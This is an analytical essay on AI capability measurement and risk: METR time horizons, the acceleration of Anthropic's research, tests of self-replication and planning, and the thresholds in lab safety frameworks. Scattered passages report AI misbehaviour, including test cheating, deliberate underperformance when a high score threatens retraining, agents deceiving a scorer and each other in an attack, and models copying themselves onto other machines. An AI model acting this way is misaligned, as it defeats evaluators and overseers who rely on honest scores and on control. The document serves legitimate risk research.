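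The time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. With the new set, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. But switching to the new tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

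The measure is least reliable for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other times are estimates. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier and smaller task set, points out that the set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, and that these were in fields where AI companies were already training their models heavily. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably.

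By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR could not fit its curve precisely, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for this model ran from about 5 hours to 66. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

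Other evidence suggests that the true figure for some kinds of coding was already far higher. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could complete coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. An agent can check its progress on such a task by running the program, which makes the task easier than its length suggests.

Cheating also distorts the results. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack on Hugging Face. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software, and the model's time horizon depended heavily on how those attempts were counted. Counting them all as failures could understate what the model can do, because finding a flaw in a test takes some problem-solving ability, but counting them as successes would credit it with work it didn't do.

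METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the new results. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both weaknesses matter for planning, because a program can rarely grade a choice between strategies.

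### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

AI may perform much worse on real tasks than on test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

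The 33-fold gap is the fairer comparison because both sides use the same models. Some of it may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of real requests were impossible whatever their length, a model would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. On the curve above, that would cut its 80 per cent horizon to a fifth of its length, with no change in the model's ability. The gap would still be more than sixfold.

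The rest is probably because real work is messier. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. A plan to gain power would be messier still, so the internal figures seem a better guide than the benchmark to how well agents would carry one out.

### Tests of AI research

A system that speeds up AI research could gain ability without first winning any contest. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early attempt to measure this. It gave people and AI agents the same seven research-engineering problems, and 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. The agents found quick improvements and then got stuck, while people kept making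 progress, which scores at only one time limit would not have shown.

Public contests allow a comparison between AI agents and people without anyone having to set up a test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026 AI agents had received credit for four recent records, according to METR (2026). The contest has some relevance to real research, because Muon, a training method that came out of it, is now used in large commercial models. However, an agent may be repeating a good idea it read about during its training, and the leaderboard does not show whether the agent thought of the idea itself.

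Speed records also leave out cost. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. It estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A hypothetical agent that gains 3 per cent for its first $1,000 and nothing after that would therefore have an expenditure horizon of $7,500, where people match its gain. The measure doesn't separate replication from cognition, because an agent scores the same whether it spends the money on one long attempt or on a hundred parallel ones.

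Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR spent ten working days in September 2026 testing whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It used five tasks, including a low-budget version of the speedrun. Evaluators can run tests like these quickly and before a model's release, but the tests can't show how much time a research team saves by using the model.

Asking the team how much AI speeds up their work doesn't settle the question either. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. The 2025 experiment has also become difficult to repeat, because the spread of AI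 tools affects which programmers and tasks end up in such a study.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR therefore looked at Anthropic's overall rate of progress. For eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

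The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

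Outsiders could not have found this acceleration themselves, because only the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump in progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a pattern in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate.

METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. AI's share seems to have grown recently. Anthropic, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research, not AI assistance.

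Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that it had been overruled, and it took no payment for the work. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removals matter more for the 80 per cent guess and the finding about bottlenecks than for the doubling, because readers can see the benchmark trend behind the doubling.

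Ajeya Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from growth in computing power and from better algorithms. If algorithms previously contributed between half and two-thirds of it, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
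2. Algorithms need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, researchers' labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the increase needed today is higher, perhaps about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close, but METR explained in May why such reports are weak evidence. The result also depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for only a third, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research spending, the increase needed would be the cube, or 8 to 27 times. If labour couldn't replace experiments at all, no increase would have been enough. So if METR is right about the cause, the strictest version of the objection about computing power is probably wrong, at least for the progress made so far.

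Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called exceeding that factor plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the threshold.

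In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. It based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Four days before that announcement, Cotra had concluded that the company had already met the threshold on observed progress. Anthropic's announcement is a forecast by the people best placed to make one, but it adds no measurement to METR's.

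Even a perfectly measured doubling would not show whether replication or cognition drives runaway AI influence. Anthropic's acceleration comes from many copies working for human researchers, who still choose much of what to study. A better model, more copies of the same model, and staff who had learned to use them well could each have contributed. A single jump in speed also doesn't show whether r is above 1.

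### Dealing with people and other agents

A planner who wants power has to deal with others who have plans of their own. Board games test this only partly, because most involve no negotiation. Diplomacy is a better test because its seven players make private agreements that nobody enforces and then move at the same time. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning program, played 40 games online against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. But Diplomacy has a short list of legal moves and every player knows what winning means, while much of the skill in a struggle for control of a company or a country lies in seeing moves that the other side hasn't considered.

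Business simulations last longer. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best early model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. Yet every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a later version, which simulates a full year, with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000. Average returns don't show how often runs collapse, which matters because a system plotting against its owner might get only one attempt.

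Persuasion studies test real people, but usually in only one conversation. The largest, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and more than 700 political questions. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 per cent, considerably more than tailoring arguments to the individual. The most persuasive models also tended to make more false statements. The study shows that AI can shift opinions on a large scale, but agreeing with a chatbot in a survey has no consequences for the participant. An official deciding whether to switch a system off could also ask colleagues, check the facts and change their mind the next day.

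Deception requires a model to understand its situation, including who is watching and what they can see. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues published five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no worrying level of either in the models they tested. Those models are now several generations old. The agents in the July incident misled one another and tried to deceive an automated scorer, so newer systems have some of the relevant skills.

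### Models that recognise a test

All these results are reliable only if the model was trying to do well. A model that can tell a test from real use might do badly in the test on purpose, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to retraining or tighter restrictions. Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

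In other experiments, models have actually underperformed. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave models arithmetic problems and a document saying that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 99 per cent to 34 per cent. Models have also held back in less artificial settings. 80,000 Hours describes one that had obtained the answers to its task and made its own answer worse so that a perfect score wouldn't reveal that it had them.

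Evaluators can look for signs that a model is strategically underperforming. When METR tested GPT-5, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI questions about how it had trained the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this, and adds that the approach will need considerable work as models improve. The approach depends on the model's written reasoning being a fair record of what it is doing, and a more capable model might learn to control what it writes.

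Deliberate underperformance on tests is a bigger problem for the cognition account than for the replication account. On the replication account, even a mediocre model could be dangerous if it spread widely enough, but it would probably be bad at hiding its abilities. The cognition account is about the systems that would be best at hiding theirs. A high score achieved without cheating still shows that a model has an ability, but a low score would become less reassuring as models improved.

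Measuring a model's real work is a partial check on whether it deliberately underperforms in tests. If a model did badly in tests but greatly accelerated its developer's research, the discrepancy would be obvious, and the model would have to be less useful to hide its ability in both. This is a good reason to continue assessments like the one at Anthropic, even though they are vague. They would help less with abilities that the developer never asks a model to use, such as manipulating its own managers.

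### What a decisive planner would need

The longest tests are still much shorter than the plans that the cognition account describes. A 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have to double six times to reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of human work. That would take a little over two years at one doubling every 131 days, or about a year and a half at one every 89 days. This isn't long, but a 50 per cent chance of finishing a six-month software project is different from foresight over six months, because nobody is changing the project's requirements to thwart the work.

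Opponents adapt when they discover a plan. A government that discovered half of one would change its passwords, its staff and possibly its laws, and might pretend that it had noticed nothing. The game Diplomacy includes opponents who adapt, but only within the rules. The July agents faced real opponents for a few days. They quickly resumed communicating after OpenAI imposed restrictions, which suggests some ability to recover from surprise, but their struggle with an imaginary check suggests little foresight.

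Researchers could combine these elements in one exercise. An agent would pursue a goal in a simulated organisation for several months while people with their own AI tools tried to stop it. The organisers would also introduce events that neither side expected. They could change the model in some runs and the number of copies in others, which would directly apply the first section's test of whether cognition or replication is the driver.

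The time each contest takes would limit how much researchers could learn from such exercises. A system that wins 60 per cent of evenly matched contests has a useful advantage, but researchers would need nearly 200 contests to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from an equal opponent. Running that many is easy if each takes an afternoon but impractical if each takes six months. Ten contests would usually be enough to identify a system that wins 95 per cent of the time, but by the time a system is that capable, it might be too late for the tests to be useful.

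## Where the two kinds of test give different answers

Nobody runs six-month contests between AI planners and human opponents, so developers have to judge new models by existing tests, and tests of cognition and replication can give opposite results. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent chance of finishing software tasks that take people more than two hours. When Palisade Research told it to break into another machine and leave a working model there, it failed in all 47 runs in which it did not refuse, according to Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, copied itself in a third of its runs.

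### Four combinations of scores

The table sorts some public examples by how they compare with the leading models of their time. The scores come from different studies, so each placement is a judgement.

| | Low on planning tests | High on planning tests |
|---|---|---|
| High on replication tests | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 |
| Low on replication tests | Most models small enough for a personal computer | GPT-5 |

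On the replication account, Qwen3.6-27B is the most worrying kind of model, because nobody can recall its weights and it runs on a single high-end graphics processor, as Min (2026) notes in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. Its planning is probably far behind the frontier. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tests agents on programming open language models by working on their weights, a hard job close to AI research. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, scored 7.5 on the test's index, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0. On the cognition account, a model like this is no great danger however many machines it reaches, unless its copies can pool their abilities.

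GPT-5 is the opposite case. It failed to install a model elsewhere, which would have reassured someone who held the replication account, but GPT-5.4 came out seven months later and succeeded in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. Under the cognition account, GPT-5's failure hardly matters, because OpenAI could run as many copies of GPT-5 as it liked.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 would be a concern under both accounts. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in Palisade's test, though with another company's weights. GLM-5.2's weights are public, and it completed the whole copying cycle in Anthropic's experiment. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it also placed third overall on a 2026 benchmark in which agents write spreadsheets, presentations and memos, but it was well behind the leader. Its rating was 1,266 and the leader's was 1,587. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the leader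 would win about 86 per cent of direct comparisons.

Under either account, a model that does badly on both kinds of test would be of little concern. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether 34 models could write a program whose copies could make working copies of their own. Five of the nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of the seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The other 18 models, which the researchers ran on their own computers in compressed form, all failed. But a low score reflects what a model can do by itself, and people can make up for a good deal of what it lacks, as the designers of the Toronto worm did.

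These placements also go out of date. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared GPT-5 with a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. They were equivalent overall at using tools, and Gemma was clearly behind only on the last of the test's six tiers. The best small models of 2026 may therefore be about as able, for many purposes, as the GPT-5 in the opposite corner of the table. If so, general ability can't explain why their replication scores differ so much.

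### One general ability or several

If a single ability determined results on both families of test, disagreements like these would be rare and developers could save money by running only one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined a related question using 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. That sum accounted for 71 per cent of the variance among 26 chat models and 78 per cent among 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Ren and colleagues treat it as a score for general capability.

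"Safetywashing" also tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety actually measure general capability, and found that many do. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with general capability, about as high as the correlation between SAT and ACT mathematics scores. Tests of inclination gave different results. More capable models were more likely to flatter users by repeating their opinions, and resistance to doing this had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. Replication and planning tests measure ability, so we might expect their scores to rise with general capability, as TruthfulQA scores do.

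Studies from 2026 mostly agree that one factor dominates, but they disagree about how much of the variance it explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70 per cent, with up to two smaller factors that were stronger than chance. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models tasks like those psychologists give people, the first component explained only 39 per cent. The general factor may look strongest where the benchmarks are most alike. The first paper similarly treats its figure partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

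METR's time horizons, the main measure of planning, do seem to follow the general factor. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a blog summary of a study by Ho and colleagues, chrisg777 reports that a single benchmark typically explained 62 per cent of the variation in time horizons, and that a score combining many benchmarks did better. No single benchmark shared more than 13 models with METR's data.

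Correlations like these can be misleadingly high because they compare models from different years. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that models far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test. METR's time horizons, for example, start with a version of GPT-2 from 2019, which would come last on any test. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across all these models, because both measure general ability plus some unrelated variation. If this year's models differ only a third as much in general ability, and the unrelated variation stays the same, the correlation among them is only 0.5. A developer choosing between current models needs the lower figure. Epoch AI gives time horizons as an example of a benchmark that correlates highly with others but on which current models still differ.

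The evidence for replication is thinner, but it also suggests a general factor plus something else. In Palisade's test, later models from the same company did better, and Air and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are improving at replication in step with the frontier. But models of the same age got very different results. Of two models released in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 left a working copy in 16 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, and GPT-5.1 did so in none of 85.

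A second pattern in ordinary benchmarks may help explain this. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, general capability accounts for about half of the variance, and a much smaller component distinguishes models that are good at operating software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Claude, while the bottom five are all from OpenAI and include GPT-5. Installing a model on an unfamiliar machine seems to be the sort of task that high scorers would do well. This is only suggestive, because the component was barely distinguishable from noise and Palisade's software may have suited some models better than others.

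Different replication tests don't always give the same answer either. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five small tasks, from duplicating a file to placing a copy in a neighbouring test environment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model built to be fast and cheap, passed all five, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed two each. Each model had one attempt per task, so that difference could easily be luck, and the results don't separate failures from refusals. The uneven results on the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench are better evidence that replication isn't a single skill.

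### What a strong correlation would show

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. There may be one deep ability, and improving it would make a model better at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities that rise together only because developers work on all of them. In the first case, a company that trained a model to do better mathematics would also make it better at replicating, even if the company didn't intend to. In the second, replication would improve only with training in related skills, such as managing servers. Companies will probably teach those skills anyway because customers pay for them, but a company could in principle leave them out. Even a very strong correlation would not show which explanation is right.

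A strong correlation between the two tests also wouldn't show that the two dangers arrive together. If both tests ranked every model in the same order, their rank correlation would be perfect, yet models might still reach a dangerous level of replication years before a dangerous level of planning, or the reverse. This is because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, not on the score at which either ability becomes dangerous.

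Ability scores don't measure how much hardware a model needs or who has access to its weights. Two models could get identical results on every ability test even if one has public weights and runs on a gaming computer, while the other needs a room full of processors and its developer guards the weights. Only the first could be running on a stranger's computer within a week.

How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what they set out to measure. Ren and colleagues compared two scores for how well models identify the limits of their knowledge. On the same questions, one score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the other only 0.20. Replication tests involve similar choices, such as whether to count refusals as failures.

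### Size of the model

Larger models are usually better at planning but harder to spread. *CogBattery* reports a correlation of 0.80 between its first component and the logarithm of a model's size. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in size brings roughly the same gain in ability, but the same hardware can hold only a tenth as many copies.

The next table shows how large the difference is, assuming 16 bits per parameter, 80 gigabytes of memory per processor, and the earlier example of a rogue population that could afford 9,000 chips. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware. It uses only 40 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster, but a machine still has to hold them all in memory.

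| Model | Memory for the weights | Processors needed | Sets of weights on 9,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 gigabytes | 1 | 9,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.5 terabytes | 19 | 473 |
| A model with 5 trillion parameters | 10 terabytes | 125 | 72 |

Compressing the weights would shrink all three models, and one set of weights can serve several agents at once, so these figures don't give the number of agents. They do show why estimates of that number depend so heavily on which model the agents run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assuming they use cheap models.

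A small model can also have an advantage in a replication test because it has less data to copy. Wizwand's *Autonomous Replication on target-1 citrusdrop* lists 16 successes in 48 runs for Qwen3.6-27B and 9 in 47 for the older Qwen3.5-122B, which is more than four times as large, though the gap could still be chance. The Claude and GPT models had to install Qwen3.5-122B, so comparing their success rates with Qwen3.6-27B's favors the smaller model.

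Anthropic's experiment with imitation household devices shows how a pass on a replication test can mislead about planning. GLM-5.2 passed, but the devices were too small for it and it ran on a separate server, as The Dispute Index points out. According to Nolan, the AI model that the program had to set up on each machine could only have been a much smaller one. If someone had switched off the server, the devices would have been left with the planning ability of small models. Someone who knew only that GLM-5.2 had passed and is a fairly strong agent might wrongly picture millions of televisions, each running a planner as good as GLM-5.2. The experiment is evidence that a large model can spread a smaller one, but we learn very little from it about what the resulting population could plan.

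The trade-off between size and ability is also shifting. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model now scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. But the best open-weight models are often large, so this progress doesn't necessarily mean that cheap hardware can run equally capable models.

### Number of agents

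Most tests of both kinds run one agent at a time and report an average, which can hide how well a large group would do. Suppose two models each solve 20 per cent of a set of tasks on a single attempt. Model A has a 20 per cent chance on every task, and model B has an 80 per cent chance on a quarter of the tasks and no chance on the rest. If 30 copies of each model try every task independently, and a computer can check the answers, A's copies solve 99.9 per cent of the tasks and B's only 25 per cent. A developer could tell the models apart by repeating each task and publishing the results for each one.

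Replication scores have the same problem. All 48 of Qwen3.6-27B's runs were against the same target, so its 33 per cent success rate doesn't show whether it would have a one-in-three chance on most similar machines or succeed on some and always fail on others. In the second case, a thousand copies could try the difficult machines for months and never succeed.

A single-agent test can miss the risks described by the replication account, which is about populations, and also those described by the cognition account, even though that account is about one superior system. Companies run thousands of copies of their best models, and these copies may be able to plan things together that one copy could not. If there is a population threshold for growth, a model could also do badly on both kinds of test when alone and still belong to a group large enough to grow. The table of four combinations leaves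 out such groups because it sorts models by what one agent did.

### Defences around the model

A model's replication score can change while the model stays the same. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It exploited flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. Once users have the fixes, those attacks stop working.

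A population's reproduction number, R, can also change while each copy's time horizon stays the same. If R is 1.6 and a software update protects three-quarters of the machines the population could use, R falls to 0.4 and the population starts to die out. A popular new device with poor security could push R up again.

Laboratory replication scores are hard to interpret without a description of the defences, because an 81 per cent success rate against weak defences is compatible with almost any rate against strong ones. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism, compared the environments in tests like Palisade's to "soft jelly". He still saw value in the research, but thought the results might look far less scary in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

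Planning scores look steadier partly because METR's tasks don't include opponents. A system's chances of persuading its owner or outmanoeuvring a government would also change, though probably more slowly, as people learned how it behaved and became more careful about what they let it do. A software company can protect millions of machines within days, while an organisation that depends on a system's advice may need years to learn to do without it.

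Developers may need to repeat replication tests more often than time-horizon tests. A time horizon measured before release should stay roughly valid until someone retrains the model or gives it better tools. A replication result can go out of date within weeks, as the model may become more or less able to replicate. People may keep using an open-weight model long after its developer has moved on, so somebody else would have to retest it.

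## Which danger company and government rules measure

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework listing the abilities the company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model reaches a set level. All three originally included a level for replication. By April 2025, none required extra safeguards based on replication ability alone.

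| Company | Original replication threshold | Date of change | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Half marks on a set of autonomy tasks (September 2023) | October 2024 | Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Getting resources and using them to run copies on rented hardware (May 2024) | February 2025 | Speeding up AI research; reasoning that could help a model evade control |
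| OpenAI | Surviving and replicating "in the wild" at a profit (December 2023) | April 2025 | AI self-improvement |

### OpenAI's three sets of rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put both replication and automated AI research under "model autonomy". A model would reach the top level, Critical, if it could survive and replicate profitably with minimal human instruction, copy itself out despite the security of the day, or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI reasoned that an escaped model would be very hard to control, and that a fully automated researcher could set off an intelligence explosion. It promised not to develop a model any further if it was still at Critical after safeguards.

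The lower levels fit the cognition account better. To reach Medium, a model had to either carry out varied chains of actions and get resources, for example by renting a server, or do simple coding tasks. High covered only AI research. A model that improved only at replication could therefore go from Medium to Critical without triggering the High warning level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) split model autonomy into three parts. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category, so it tests for the ability before major releases and holds back a model that reaches High until safeguards are ready. It moved long-range autonomy and ARA to a new list of Research Categories, for which it promises to study the threat, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The only response it lists for ARA is to make it a Tracked Category.

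OpenAI therefore kept replication in the framework, though it deleted persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that some experts welcomed a stronger emphasis on autonomous replication. They were partly right, because replication now had its own entry, but no level of it obliged OpenAI to delay a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the revision, also approved of the Research Categories, though it put them among its less central points.

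OpenAI said the threat models for ARA and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" for them to be Tracked Categories. A Tracked Category has to meet five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify which of these replication failed. Measurability seems the most likely, because a test has to closely track the potential for severe harm, and a working copy on a second machine is poor evidence of that potential. Replication fits the last criterion better than most dangers do, since nobody can recall weights once they have spread.

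OpenAI also defined ARA narrowly. The model's illegal activities must add up to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the model must cause that harm without using any ability from a Tracked Category, such as hacking. The rogue population in the earlier example, which stole $200 million a year, would take a thousand years to do $200 billion of damage. Even if it took over the whole email fraud market, worth $4 billion a year, it would take 50 years. Replication could hardly meet this definition unless the copies also found a way to injure people on a large scale.

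Copies that spread by hacking would come under OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, which has become its most important in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. This threshold is an imperfect substitute for one on replication. It would raise a false alarm about a model that can break in but seldom leaves a working copy, like Claude Opus 4 in Palisade's experiment, but that error is fairly harmless. It would also miss a model that spread by renting servers under false names, and that error could matter more.

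The latest rules rely less on thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face incident, explains why the company had paused some training for two weeks. In it, OpenAI also promises a revised framework built around monitoring, security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

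These measures make escape harder whether or not a model has passed a replication test, but people still have to decide to give the order. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. That hour is much longer than 35 seconds, though much shorter than the three weeks that passed in the summer between the first alert and the discovery of the attack.

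### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required Anthropic to apply its next level of safeguards, including stronger protection for the weights, if a model completed half of a set of autonomy tasks developed with advice from ARC Evals. Anthropic treated this result as an early sign of the ability to replicate.

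The second version, in October 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" based on software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research. In effect, the company went back to using autonomy tasks as a warning sign of other dangers, which Ngo says was the original purpose of ARA.

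Version 3, from February 2026, has no replication threshold either. It covers two dangers besides chemical and biological weapons. One is AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. The other is AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems and enough skill at deception to commit sabotage with lasting consequences. The second is close to Hubinger's sabotage scenario.

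Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had the plainest replication threshold of the three, describing a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies on rented hardware. The February 2025 version left this out and added levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily well enough to undermine human control. Google DeepMind's announcement focused on these additions and on security, and gave no separate reason for removing the replication level. A third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation.

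### The account behind the thresholds

All three companies now have thresholds for AI research, but they differ on how much acceleration is too much. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (in its example, about four weeks instead of 20), sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold, which it says it has met, is a doubling of the pace of progress. The two companies use different baselines, but a company that had doubled its pace would have to more than double it again to reach OpenAI's figure.

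These choices mostly fit the cognition account, because they concern how fast ability grows and whether a model could deceive the people who check it. They fit the intermediate account even better, since the acceleration would probably come from thousands of copies working inside the company. Cybersecurity thresholds are relevant to both accounts, because hacking helps a system spread and get past an opponent.

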